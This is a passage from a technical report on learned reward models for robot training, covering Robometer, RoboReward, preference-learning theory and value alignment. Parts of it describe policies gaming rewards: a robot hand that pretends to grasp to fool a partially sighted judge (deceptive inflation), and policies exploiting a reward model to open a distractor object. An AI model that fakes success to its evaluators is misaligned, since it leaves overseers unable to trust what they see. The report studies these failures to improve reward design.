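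The best evidence for RoboReward's practical value is a trial on a real robot arm, where the reward was a single score at the end of each episode. Before training, the policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of attempts and opened a drawer in 10%. Training with rewards from RoboReward 8B raised these rates to 50% and 80%, compared with 10% and 45% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 75% and 90% for a person's success labels. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

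### How Robometer combines progress and comparisons

Liang and colleagues' model, Robometer, learns from progress labels and comparisons together. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B and takes an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The equal length prevents the model from treating a longer video as better.

The researchers insert extra tokens into this input, which are learned vectors with no text or image of their own. A progress token follows every frame of the first video, and a single preference token comes at the very end. Because of the causal mask, the progress token after frame 5 can draw on the instruction and frames 1 to 5, while the preference token can draw on both complete videos. Small networks turn the model's outputs at these positions into predictions. Training minimizes the sum of three losses,

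$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

The progress loss trains the model to predict how far the task has advanced at each frame. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so frame 4 of 8 has a target of 0.5. The model assigns probabilities to ten levels between 0 and 1, and its prediction is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. The success loss trains the model to predict whether the task is complete at each frame. It gives extra weight to frames where the task is complete because they are rarer.

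The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy, with $1/(1+e^{-z})$ as the probability that the first video is better. The model computes $z$ at the preference token from both videos at once, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model $z$ would be the difference between two separately computed scores.

The policy's reward comes from the progress predictions, not from $z$, so the comparisons affect the reward only by changing the network that the progress and preference predictions share. A Preference Transformer predicts the comparisons from its step rewards, whereas Robometer can in principle predict that one video is preferred and still assign higher progress to the other.

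When Liang and colleagues tried an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately, the rank correlation on unseen scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.33. They think direct comparison makes better use of the pretrained model's attention, which can relate details of one video to details of the other.

### Where Robometer's comparisons come from

A program constructs the pairs during training, in three ways:

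- **Different quality.** The program takes two attempts at the same task and labels the success, or the attempt with the higher progress score, as better.
- **Different tasks.** It takes recordings of two tasks and picks one of their instructions. The matching recording is better, and the other gets a progress target of 0.
- **Rewinding.** It takes part of a successful recording and makes a second version that runs partly or entirely backward. The forward version is better, and the progress targets fall wherever the video runs backward. A robot that puts a cup down and then appears to pick it up again should lose the credit it had earned.

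In these comparisons, the "better" video is nearly always the one that comes closer to completing the instruction, rather than the one a person preferred. Nobody watched the pairs and chose between them. People performed the demonstrations and labeled some outcomes, and RoboArena's human scores determine the order in some pairs, but RoboArena supplies only about 12,000 of more than a million recordings. The labels do not capture other preferences, such as wanting the robot to close a drawer quietly.

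The advantage of comparisons is that they can use recordings that lack reliable progress labels. If a robot lifts a cup and then drops it, its progress is unclear, but the attempt is clearly worse than a success. The training set, RBM-1M, covers 21 kinds of robot. About 13% of its recordings come from collections that mix successes and failures, and most of those are simulated.

### What the ablation says about each ingredient

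Liang and colleagues tested the parts of this method in an ablation, adding or replacing them one at a time. The test recordings came from three universities and showed scenes absent from the training data. The last column gives the average difference in final reward between successful and failed attempts.

| Training method | Correlation with time | Rank correlation | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
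| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed recordings also added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Smaller network in place of the vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The paper's text gives 976 test recordings and a final rank correlation of 0.66, but its tables give 571 and 0.64. The methods rank in the same order with either set of figures.

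With progress labels alone, the reward behaved much like the stopwatch, rising steadily during successful recordings but hardly distinguishing them from failures. Adding comparisons largely corrected this even before the model had trained on any failed recordings, because rewound recordings and mismatched instructions had already supplied artificial failures. Training on real and simulated failures improved the reward further. In a separate test on simulated household tasks, the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with comparisons and to 0.92 with failures. Those failures came from adding random noise to the robot's actions in both the training and test data, which probably made them easier to recognize.

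Rewinding was the most useful way to build pairs. Without it, the rank correlation on unseen scenes dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without different-task pairs and 0.59 without pairs that involve poor attempts. But rewound and mismatched videos also have progress targets, so removing them removes those targets as well as the comparisons.

RoboReward's results suggest that negative examples may matter more than the pairwise format. RoboReward 4B reached a rank correlation of 0.50 on the same recordings without any comparisons, using relabeled instructions and clipped videos as negative examples. Robometer reached 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data, starting from the same Qwen model. This gain is much smaller than the jump from 0.31 to 0.54 in the ablation. Part of it may also come from Robometer's finer scale, because RoboReward has only five possible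 scores and ties earn no credit in this measure. Comparisons probably help, but much of the gain in the ablation could come from including bad behavior in the training data.

The value of pretraining is harder to determine because the ablation did not include the same 4-billion-parameter network trained from random weights. The replacement was an enlarged version of ReWiND, an earlier reward model, with 500 million parameters and a different architecture. It also still used pretrained image and sentence encoders, whose weights stayed fixed. Liang and colleagues take the drop to 0.01 as confirmation that a large pretrained model is essential, but it shows only that this particular network failed to learn the ranking from the same data.

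Another experiment shows that this pretraining is not sufficient. They trained the original Qwen model and the finished Robometer on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 recordings, mostly of failures. Qwen reached a rank correlation of 0.10 and Robometer 0.80. Without this training, Robometer still scored 0.44. Both models had the same general knowledge of images and language, so the difference must come from Robometer's earlier training on robot videos. That training combined more data with comparisons, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

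None of these tests replaces the constructed comparisons with comparisons made by people. They show how to make a model better at recognizing task completion, but not whether human preferences would improve it further.

### The robot trials

Liang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a real robot arm. The arm started with $\pi_0$, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The task was to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table, and $\pi_0$ succeeded in 20% of attempts. The reward model scored the robot's progress and determined when the task was complete, so a person only had to reset the scene.

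After about 40 minutes of robot time, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85% of attempts, and the one trained with RoboReward 4B succeeded in 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled an object other than the bowl. During training, it produced 45 false positives and 6 correct detections of success, while Robometer produced no false positives and 18 correct detections. Each false positive ended the attempt and rewarded the wrong behavior.

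The second task was to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, but RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward frequently accepted corn that had landed near the pot, and the robot then moved on to the lid.

With 20 test attempts per policy, the bowl task produced 17 successes against 11. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so that gap could be due to chance. The differences in successes on the corn task, 14 against 4, and in false positives are much clearer.

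The trial was also harder for RoboReward than its developers' own tests. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to give one score at the end of an episode, but here it had to score unfinished attempts and stop them. Robometer has a separate success output trained for this purpose. Liang and colleagues chose the 4B version of RoboReward because it ranked their test recordings slightly better than the 8B version (0.50 against 0.47), although the 8B version is far ahead on RoboRewardBench. The trial therefore shows that Robometer is the better complete system for this use, but it can't show how much of the advantage comes from comparisons.

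Robometer's advantage was smaller when it only had to detect failures. On 100 recordings of seven tasks, it caught 77% of failures and correctly recognized 70% of successes, averaged over the tasks. RoboReward 4B caught 69% of failures and recognized 63% of successes. Liang and colleagues note that cameras do not show contact forces or how firmly a robot holds an object. Robometer also receives only eight frames, however long the recording, so it can miss a brief but decisive event.

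### Newer models and outside checks

Later work also found that RoboReward tends to accept the wrong object. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that should put an onion in a pot but moves an egg and leaves the onion on the table. The correct score is 1, but RoboReward 4B gave 4 and RoboReward 8B gave 5. Both sizes of Qwen3-VL, RoboReward's starting model, also gave 5 without further training, so RoboReward may have inherited the problem. The paper's own model gave the correct score, though this is a single example chosen by its developers.

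*CriticHack* (2026) trained five policies on Robometer's reward and checked whether they opened a distractor, an object other than the intended one. On average, the distractor's widest opening was 3.96 mm larger than under the starting policy, with an uncertainty range of about 2.1 to 5.9 mm. When the reward was multiplied by a second model's verdict, the increase was 1.27 mm, which is not clearly different from zero. These movements are small, but they suggest that Robometer's record of no false positives in the bowl trial will not hold everywhere.

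*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) treats Robometer as an upper bound for its own reward and tests both on about 40,000 recordings from four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulator. LIBERO has only five such groups, and Robometer's training data includes four of them, so at least three of the tested groups were in that data. This makes the comparison a poor test of how well Robometer generalizes.

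*FLORA* (2026) introduces another reward model, Flora-Rewarder, and compares it with newer general models such as Kimi K3. It gives the general models the same instructions and frames as Flora-Rewarder, but takes the results of specialized reward models from their own publications. Those publications used different procedures and different numbers of test recordings (976 in one, 567 in another), so small differences between the specialized models' results are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

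*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey with its own benchmark of real robot recordings, considers step-by-step rewards more demanding than a single judgment at the end. It argues that models giving step-by-step rewards still need to withdraw credit when a robot undoes its work, check requirements that movement does not reveal, and decline to answer when the camera misses the decisive view. Robometer's rewound videos address the first need, but none of its three losses provides a way to decline to answer.

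## How much of a person's intent these rewards capture

Robometer's labels record how far a robot has got with an instruction, but a person may want more from the robot than finishing the instruction. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six targets that developers could give an AI system. Different targets could lead a household robot to act differently when someone tells it to clear a kitchen table that holds dirty plates, a pile of unopened letters and a flatmate's half-finished jigsaw puzzle.

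| Target | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Removes everything, perhaps by sweeping it onto the floor |
| Expressed intention | Washes the plates and moves the letters and puzzle without damage |
| Revealed preference | Pushes the letters into a drawer unopened, as the person always does |
| Informed preference | Puts the electricity company's final warning on top, because the person would want to see it if they knew about it |
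| Interest | Also puts out a reminder of a medical checkup, which the person would rather skip even knowing the risks |
| Values | Keeps the flatmate's puzzle safe, although the person would happily throw it away |

The CLIP reward starts from an instruction, whereas a comparison gives an expressed preference, which a person states when asked. This differs from a revealed preference, which others infer from the person's everyday behavior. Like an instruction, an expressed preference can fail to capture what the person intends. For example, someone who watches two clips of a robot clearing a table may pick the faster one without noticing where the robot put the letters that were on it.

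Gabriel finds problems with every target. People sometimes prefer things that harm them or others, and someone who has had little may have learned to want little. Preferences based on full information avoid some mistakes but can still be malicious. Interests aren't enough either, since stealing may be in a person's interest. Gabriel favors principles that combine several of the targets, which leaves open whose principles they should be. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are insufficient, but notes that developers still rely heavily on preferences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

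For tasks like closing a drawer or kneeling, all six rows would usually be the same, so robotics researchers can mostly ignore the differences between them, but those differences matter once a robot works in someone's home.

### The argument for reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, aim at intentions. They propose to learn a reward function from a user's feedback and then train an agent on it, which separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. Their argument needs three premises:

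1. People's judgments of behavior reveal what they intend.
2. A model can learn those judgments accurately enough.
3. A policy that optimizes the model behaves as intended.

In support of the first, Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. For example, people could recognize a good backflip without knowing how to program one. The user also doesn't have to work out which of the robot's movements led to the result, because the learning algorithm does that.

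One argument for the second premise is that most people manage to learn what others intend. The concepts involved are fuzzy, but machine learning has already captured fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture look like a cat, from enough labeled examples. The accuracy figures in the earlier sections are mixed evidence for this premise. The third premise depends on what a policy does once it starts searching for high scores.

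Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward must exist. If at least one sequence of events counts as acceptable behavior, then some reward function makes exactly the acceptable sequences the best ones. One example is a non-Markovian function that gives reward only while the whole history so far is acceptable. The argument does not include a method for finding such a function from people's answers, and the researchers stress that success is not guaranteed. They also set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine the preferences of several users, and when an agent should disobey.

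### What a sentence leaves out

When people state a goal in a sentence, they leave out nearly everything they take for granted. Someone who says "Close the drawer" doesn't mention the glass on the counter, the child sleeping next door, or the fingers on the drawer's edge.

The CLIP reward misses a further part of a person's intent because it compares each camera frame only with the goal. Suppose a robot closes the drawer slowly, and four successive frames have cosine similarities of 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 to the sentence "a closed drawer", for a total of 1.00. A robot that slams the drawer might get 0.22, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.28, a total of 1.06. The slam earns a higher reward because the goal frame appears sooner. If the slam knocks over a glass outside the picture, the total is still 1.06. Replacing the sentence with a photograph of a closed drawer, as Cui and colleagues did for their kitchen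 tasks, doesn't solve this problem, because the photograph also shows only the result.

A longer sentence helps little if the final frame can't show what the added words describe. A drawer closed gently looks like any other closed drawer, so "gently" matches nothing in the final frame. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives "Do not go over the water" as an example of feedback in words. That request concerns the whole path, and a frame of the robot on dry land doesn't show whether it crossed the water to get there. A video encoder such as RoboCLIP's could in principle detect the difference, but the user still has to think of the condition in advance.

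Gabriel suggests that understanding what lies behind an instruction may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Vision-language models that generate text have at least trained on much more writing about these things than CLIP has, so they may fill some gaps that CLIP can't. But a model can use this knowledge in a reward only if it is prompted to, and RL-VLM-F prompts it to judge which image better achieves the stated goal.

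Comparisons can capture preferences that a task description leaves out. A person who sees a glass fall in one clip will pick the other, even if they didn't think about breakage when they described the task.

### Whether people judge outcomes or decisions

To use that choice, the reward model needs an assumption about how people judge. The usual one is that people favor the segment with the higher total of step rewards, weighted or not. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. Their measure is regret, the amount of reward that a segment gives up compared with the best possible behavior. In an environment without chance events it is

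$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R_\sigma+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

where $R_\sigma$ is the segment's summed reward and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that an agent can still collect from state $s$. Regret takes the place of summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a door, and starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps toward the door, and in the other it takes two steps away.

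| | Toward the door | Away from the door |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| Best reward still possible at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Summed reward gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, while regret gives the first clip 0.98, which is surely closer to what people would say. In Knox and colleagues' other example, a car speeding toward a brick wall has lost no points yet, so its summed reward is higher than that of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape.

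Knox and colleagues tested which assumption describes people better by teaching participants a delivery game with known payoffs and collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. Regret fits slightly better, but neither assumption predicts individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because any model has a loss of at least 0.69 on an answer of "same". When the researchers trained policies on all the answers, both assumptions led to near-optimal play. With small subsets, regret did so more often.

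The regret model also has a weakness, which is that it assumes people can recognize good decisions. A novice watching a chess program would probably judge by who won. The model also assumes that people prefer a sensible choice to a lucky one, while Hindsight Preference Learning assumes the opposite about the winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are trained or asked. If so, the instructions given to labelers partly determine what their answers mean.

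*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people answer by regret but researchers fit the answers as if they were based on summed reward, as most researchers do. The formulas suggest that the fitted step reward would be 0 for the best available action and negative for every other action, so a policy that maximized it would still behave correctly. But this reward would measure how good each action is in that particular environment. If someone moved a door, for example, the same steps would keep the same rewards even though some would now be wrong.

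### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even if people follow the assumed formula exactly, unlimited comparisons from them may fit many different reward functions, in which case the reward is only partially identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined about the reward.

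If people compare only complete runs, the data can't fix how the reward is spread along the way. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching the kitchen. Another reward function pays 4 for entering the hallway and takes the 4 back when the robot leaves it for the kitchen. Ignoring discounting, a run through the hallway to the kitchen earns 10 under both, so no comparison of such runs can tell them apart. In general, a designer can pick any function $\Phi$ that has the same value in all starting states and replace the reward $R$ with

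$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

without changing any answer. This kind of ambiguity is harmless for finding the best policy, which stays the same. Comparisons of short stretches as well as complete runs remove it, at least in theory, if they cover every possible stretch and include stretches of different lengths.

A more troublesome gap appears when people never make mistakes. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either loses 10 or wins some amount, with equal odds. If the win is worth 11, the gamble gains 0.5 on average, and if the win is worth 9, it loses 0.5. A perfect judge who compares outcomes ranks them the same way in both cases (win, safe, loss), so the ranking doesn't show whether to gamble.

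People's mistakes in comparing two options can help show how strongly they prefer one, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that mistakes are less frequent when the difference in reward is larger. This works only if people err in exactly this pattern. If someone errs because the video is blurry, the mistake doesn't show how much the difference matters to them.

Comparing segments of equal length also leaves the reward's zero point undetermined, and rescaling can't fix this. In a task that ends at the goal, adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse which behavior is best without changing the answer to any of these comparisons. The robot that loses 1 point per step does best by hurrying to the door. If 2 points are added to every step, it gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues found that summed-reward models failed catastrophically in such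 tasks without a correction, and they suspect that this is partly why researchers so often give all episodes a fixed length. A CLIP reward can have the same problem even though it isn't learned from comparisons. Its cosine similarities are usually positive, so if an episode ends on success, the agent gives up future reward by finishing.

Most of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues catalogue is harmless while the environment stays the same, but they prove that it can cause harm when the environment's rules change. For example, a reward inferred from someone's demonstrations can be almost arbitrary wherever the robot's actions have different effects in the new environment.

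### Judges who see part of the scene

The results so far assume that people know what happened in the clips they judge. In 2017, people misjudged a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Video gives little sense of depth, so a hand in front of an object can seem to be holding it.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mention this case and develop a general theory of such errors. In their model, a judge sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard fitting does not account for the belief, so with enough data it learns how good each behavior looks to the judge, and the policy then maximizes this apparent quality.

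Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes people overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, and thereby gets a higher score. In overjustification, the policy corrects people's underestimates at a cost that isn't worth paying. They prove that when the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best, it must show at least one of the two. (The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation.)

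The grasping hand can illustrate both. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, minus 0.05 for the time it takes. Holding the object up to the camera afterwards removes all doubt but subtracts another 0.10. A judge who sees the hand in front of the object assigns some probability to the grasp being real, regardless of the time taken.

| Behavior | True return | Apparent return if the judge is 80% sure | Apparent return if the judge is 95% sure |
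|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Pretended grasp | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Real grasp, held up to the camera | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The trusting judge scores the pretended grasp highest, which is called deceptive inflation. With the more skeptical judge, the robot learns to show off every object it picks up, which is called overjustification. Neither judge made a mistake given what they could see, so labeling the same videos more carefully would not help.

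A designer who knew the judge's beliefs could only partly correct for them. Both grasps produce the same image, so the designer can infer only their average value under the judge's belief from the answers. Ignoring the small time penalty, an 80% belief that the grasp is real gives $0.8\times1+0.2\times0=0.8$. A reward function that values the real grasp at 0 and the pretended one at 4 also gives 0.8 and fits the answers equally well. Lang and colleagues tried such a correction in four small simulated tests, in which an agent installs software and a judge sees only the log. Standard fitting led to the wrong policy in all four. The corrected version found the right policy in three, one of which the researchers attribute to luck.

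This limit affects both approaches. A CLIP reward is computed from the same flat image that the judge sees. A Preference Transformer receives the simulator's states, which may well record whether the fingers touch the object, but its labels lack that information because they come from people who watched a video. Lang and colleagues show that Inverse Preference Learning has the same problem. Giving the judge a second camera view or a touch sensor reading would help more than changing the architecture.

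### Many people, one score

Most preference datasets combine the answers of many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a single score learned from such data represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is answering, what instructions they received or how tired they are.

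Bradley-Terry fitting provably ranks items by their Borda count, a voting-theory rule that scores each item by its average probability of winning against the others. The ranking reflects how often people prefer an item but ignores how much it matters to them.

Their example is whether a chatbot that advises students on paying for college should mention Pell Grants, which support students from low-income families. Suppose mentioning the grants has a utility of −1 for the 80% of users who have high incomes and find the information mildly annoying, and a utility of 10 for the other 20%. The average utility of mentioning them is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$. But four in five users prefer the answer without them, so the fitted score for leaving them out is higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$.

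The fitted ranking matches the average value if the disagreement is noise that affects all items alike. In general, though, no method can recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many people answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that the average is always the better target, because it gives great influence to people with the most extreme preferences. They also note that the Borda count can give people a reason to answer dishonestly.

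Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each item, much as HPSv3 later did for images. They tested it on a collection of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts written to trick chatbots. A model that learned the range and ranked answers by its low end did so for 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The range shows disagreement but doesn't resolve it, and the researchers chose to rank by the low end.

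A robot that learns only from its owner's comparisons mostly avoids mixing different people's standards, although one person's standards can also change from day to day. A CLIP reward still mixes them, because CLIP was trained on captions written by many people.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All these problems concern how well comparisons recover preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences would be the wrong target even if they were recovered perfectly.

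In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when asked, using concepts such as "considerate" or "fair" that carry far more meaning than a ranking. Two people may both pick the clip in which the robot leaves the letters sealed, one out of concern for privacy and the other because opening them takes longer. Their answers are identical, but only the first would object to a robot that reads the letters through their envelopes.

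A single score also assumes that people can always compare two options. Someone may be unable to say whether a tidier home is worth a loss of privacy. This is usually labeled a tie, but a tie means that the options are equally good, so a small improvement to one should make it the better choice. A person torn between tidiness and privacy, however, will be just as torn if the robot also dusts the shelf. Christiano and colleagues let their judges decline to compare two clips, but then dropped the pair, so the reward model still put both clips on one scale.

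People's choices deviate from consistent preferences in systematic ways, not just through random noise. Their choices depend on how a question is framed, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. These biases are hard to correct for because, according to a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, behavior alone can't distinguish a person who pursues their preferences imperfectly from one who systematically works against them. Ruling out the second, absurd interpretation requires information or assumptions beyond the choices themselves.

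Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even clear, stable and consistent preferences can be a poor guide to what an AI system should do. A person may sincerely want a flatmate's puzzle in the trash, and the theory of preference satisfaction doesn't rule that out. They would have an AI system follow standards that fit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A good domestic robot doesn't throw away other people's belongings, even if its owner prefers the clip in which it does. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, which include most of the robot tasks in this report.

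One reply is that comparisons can be useful evidence of what is good without defining it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* describes preferences as priorities among options that rest on a person's underlying goals and values, so each choice would be a clue to them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that only serve some further end. It cites theorists who have shown how preferences could be calculated from such criteria. It also describes aiming at values directly as appealing, since preferences reflect only a person's current understanding of the options.

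*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a reward function can encode any desired behavior, if necessary by depending on history, and that methods of learning it can aim at any of Gabriel's targets. It concedes that rewards may not be the best way to express norms. A designer can also ask labelers which clip better follows the house rules, instead of which one they prefer. Their answers then carry information about a standard that they may not personally like.

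Under this reply, comparisons are still a useful tool, but a score fitted to them can no longer be assumed to be the true reward. We still need an account of how values lead to choices, and the result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite implies that we can't get one from choices alone. Better ways for people to state what they want would help, but the 2025 survey found no research in its sample that explicitly tried to develop them.

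### Feedback as evidence about one reward

Jeon and colleagues give the evidence view a mathematical form. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behavior, and the person is more likely to choose options whose behavior has a high reward:

$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\,r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

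The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. For a comparison, the options are the two clips, and with $\beta=1$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For a sentence, the options are all the sentences the person could have said, and a sentence's reward is the average reward of the behaviors that fit it. For switching a robot off, the options are stopping the robot and letting it continue. Each observation then updates the probabilities of the candidate rewards by Bayes' rule.

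The scheme shows how much a single answer reveals about a person's intent. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can cross a rug or go around it. If both paths end at the goal, a person who picks the detour reveals a preference about the rug but not about the goal.

It also shows how a robot can draw the wrong conclusion from what a person leaves unsaid. Suppose reaching the door adds 2 to the reward, and crossing the rug reduces it by either 0 or 4, with equal probability. The person says "go to the door", though they could have said "go to the door, but not over the rug". With $\beta=1$, someone who minds the rug would say the short sentence only 12% of the time, while someone who doesn't would say it half the time. The short sentence therefore lowers the probability that the person minds from 0.50 to 0.19. If they then choose the detour over the rug in a comparison, the probability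 rises only to 0.32, and it takes two more such choices to pass 0.50. But if the longer sentence never occurred to them, the short one was no evidence either way, and a single comparison should have raised the probability to 0.66. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which options the person was choosing from.

A pure CLIP reward and a learned preference reward differ both in the kind of feedback they use and in whether later feedback can change them. CLIP's reward is the cosine similarity between its embeddings of the image and the task description, so once the description is fixed, a user's later objection can't change the score. A preference model has to fit new preference judgments when its designers retrain it, but a single fitted network represents only one of the rewards that would explain the data equally well.

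Combining sentences and comparisons should therefore help if each rules out rewards that the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources that meet this condition always determine more about the reward together than either does alone. They add that most sources leave similar rewards open when all the data comes from one environment, and that feedback from several environments could rule out more of them.

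## What happens when scenes, robots or tasks change

Feedback from several environments helps because a reward model trained in only one can rely on anything that happened to stay the same there, and input shift changes those things. Whether a particular change matters depends on the model's inputs. A CLIP reward depends on a camera image and a sentence, so repainting a robot can alter it, but repainting can't affect a Preference Transformer that receives only joint angles and motor commands. If the robot gains a joint, CLIP still gets an ordinary picture, but the Preference Transformer gets a longer list of numbers than it was trained on.

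### Textures and cameras

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues measured the effect of appearance by training the kneeling humanoid in three versions of the same simulated scene:

| Camera | Textures | Kneeling success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Original | More realistic | 91% |
| Repositioned | More realistic | 100% |

The robot and the task stayed the same, so the first 55 points came entirely from changing the colors of the robot and its background. The original camera moves with the robot, while the repositioned one stays in place and points slightly downward. The new camera added only nine points here, but the researchers note that the original view can make some other poses impossible to judge. They did not test the new camera with the old textures, so it is unclear whether a better view would have made up for the unrealistic colors.

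The mountain car, which could be trained only after realistic textures were added, shows the problem in more detail because its position is a single number against which the CLIP reward can be plotted. In the plain line drawing, the reward peaked roughly where it should, at the top of the hill, but the curve leading there was irregular. With textures and goal-baseline regularization, the curve became smooth, and with strong regularization it resembled the slope of the hill.

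An agent learns from the differences in reward between the states it visits, so a peak in the right place isn't enough. Suppose the rewards at five positions from the valley to the summit are 0.220, 0.226, 0.219, 0.223 and 0.228. The summit has the highest reward, but at the second position the reward falls whichever way the car moves. The agent has to go through lower rewards before it can find the higher one at the summit. Rewards of 0.220, 0.222, 0.224, 0.226 and 0.228 have the same peak but increase with every step uphill.

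Training adjusted CLIP's image encoder to separate the kinds of pictures that people post with captions. Few web captions distinguish two line drawings in which a small shape sits slightly further left or right, so CLIP's training gives no reason to expect the similarity to change steadily between them. This fits the conjecture of Rocamonde and colleagues about realistic scenes. However, their textures also made the drawing look more like the car and mountain in the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of realism in general from that of a better match with the prompt.

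Unrealistic textures are mainly a problem in simulation, but changes of viewpoint also cause problems in real kitchens. *MARVL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, plots the raw CLIP reward over recordings of correct behavior and finds that it often falls as the robot approaches the goal. In another test, the camera switches to a random viewpoint every five steps. The raw reward fluctuates drastically, while the reward from the paper's encoder, which is fine-tuned for this purpose, stays consistent. Constant switching is a harsher test than bumping a camera once. A new viewpoint that lowered every score by the same amount would leave the ranking of states unchanged, so the harm comes from changes in which states score highest.

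Newer reward models also depend on the camera view, including Robometer, which could still rank attempts in unseen scenes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tests 27 models, not including CLIP similarity, on 1,117 videos of real robots. Annotators marked when a task progressed or regressed and whether each camera showed enough to tell. The models had to predict the direction of each change. Each model's score is the average of its F1 values for progress and regress. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the model predicted.

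Robometer's score fell from 0.58 with a sufficient camera view to 0.53 with a reduced view of the same moments in the same attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.62 to 0.56, and RynnValue-8B, a specialized model, fell from 0.57 to 0.44. Five models that accept camera views as separate inputs all did better with a poor main view and two other views than with one good view. None of the 27 models could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. When no camera showed the task, most of the models that compared two frames still reported progress.

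### Word order, negation and position

A change of wording can mislead a reward model in two ways. The model can assign different rewards to descriptions of the same scene, such as "the red block on the blue block" and "the blue block under the red block". It can also assign the same reward to "the red block on the blue block" and "the blue block on the red block", which contain the same words but describe different scenes.

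CLIP's training did little to teach it this difference. For each image, the model had to pick out the correct caption from among 32,767 others, nearly all of which described unrelated pictures. It could usually do this by using only the objects each caption mentioned. The other captions seldom included one with the same words in a different order, so ignoring word order did little harm to the model's performance.

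Negation should cause similar trouble because captions mostly name what a picture shows. People are more likely to caption a photograph of an empty table "a wooden table" than "a table without a cup". If the encoder responds mainly to the word "cup", a robot with the goal "a table without a cup" may earn more reward while the cup is still there. This prediction is based on the training data rather than a robot experiment. Writing the goal as "an empty table" would be a sensible precaution.

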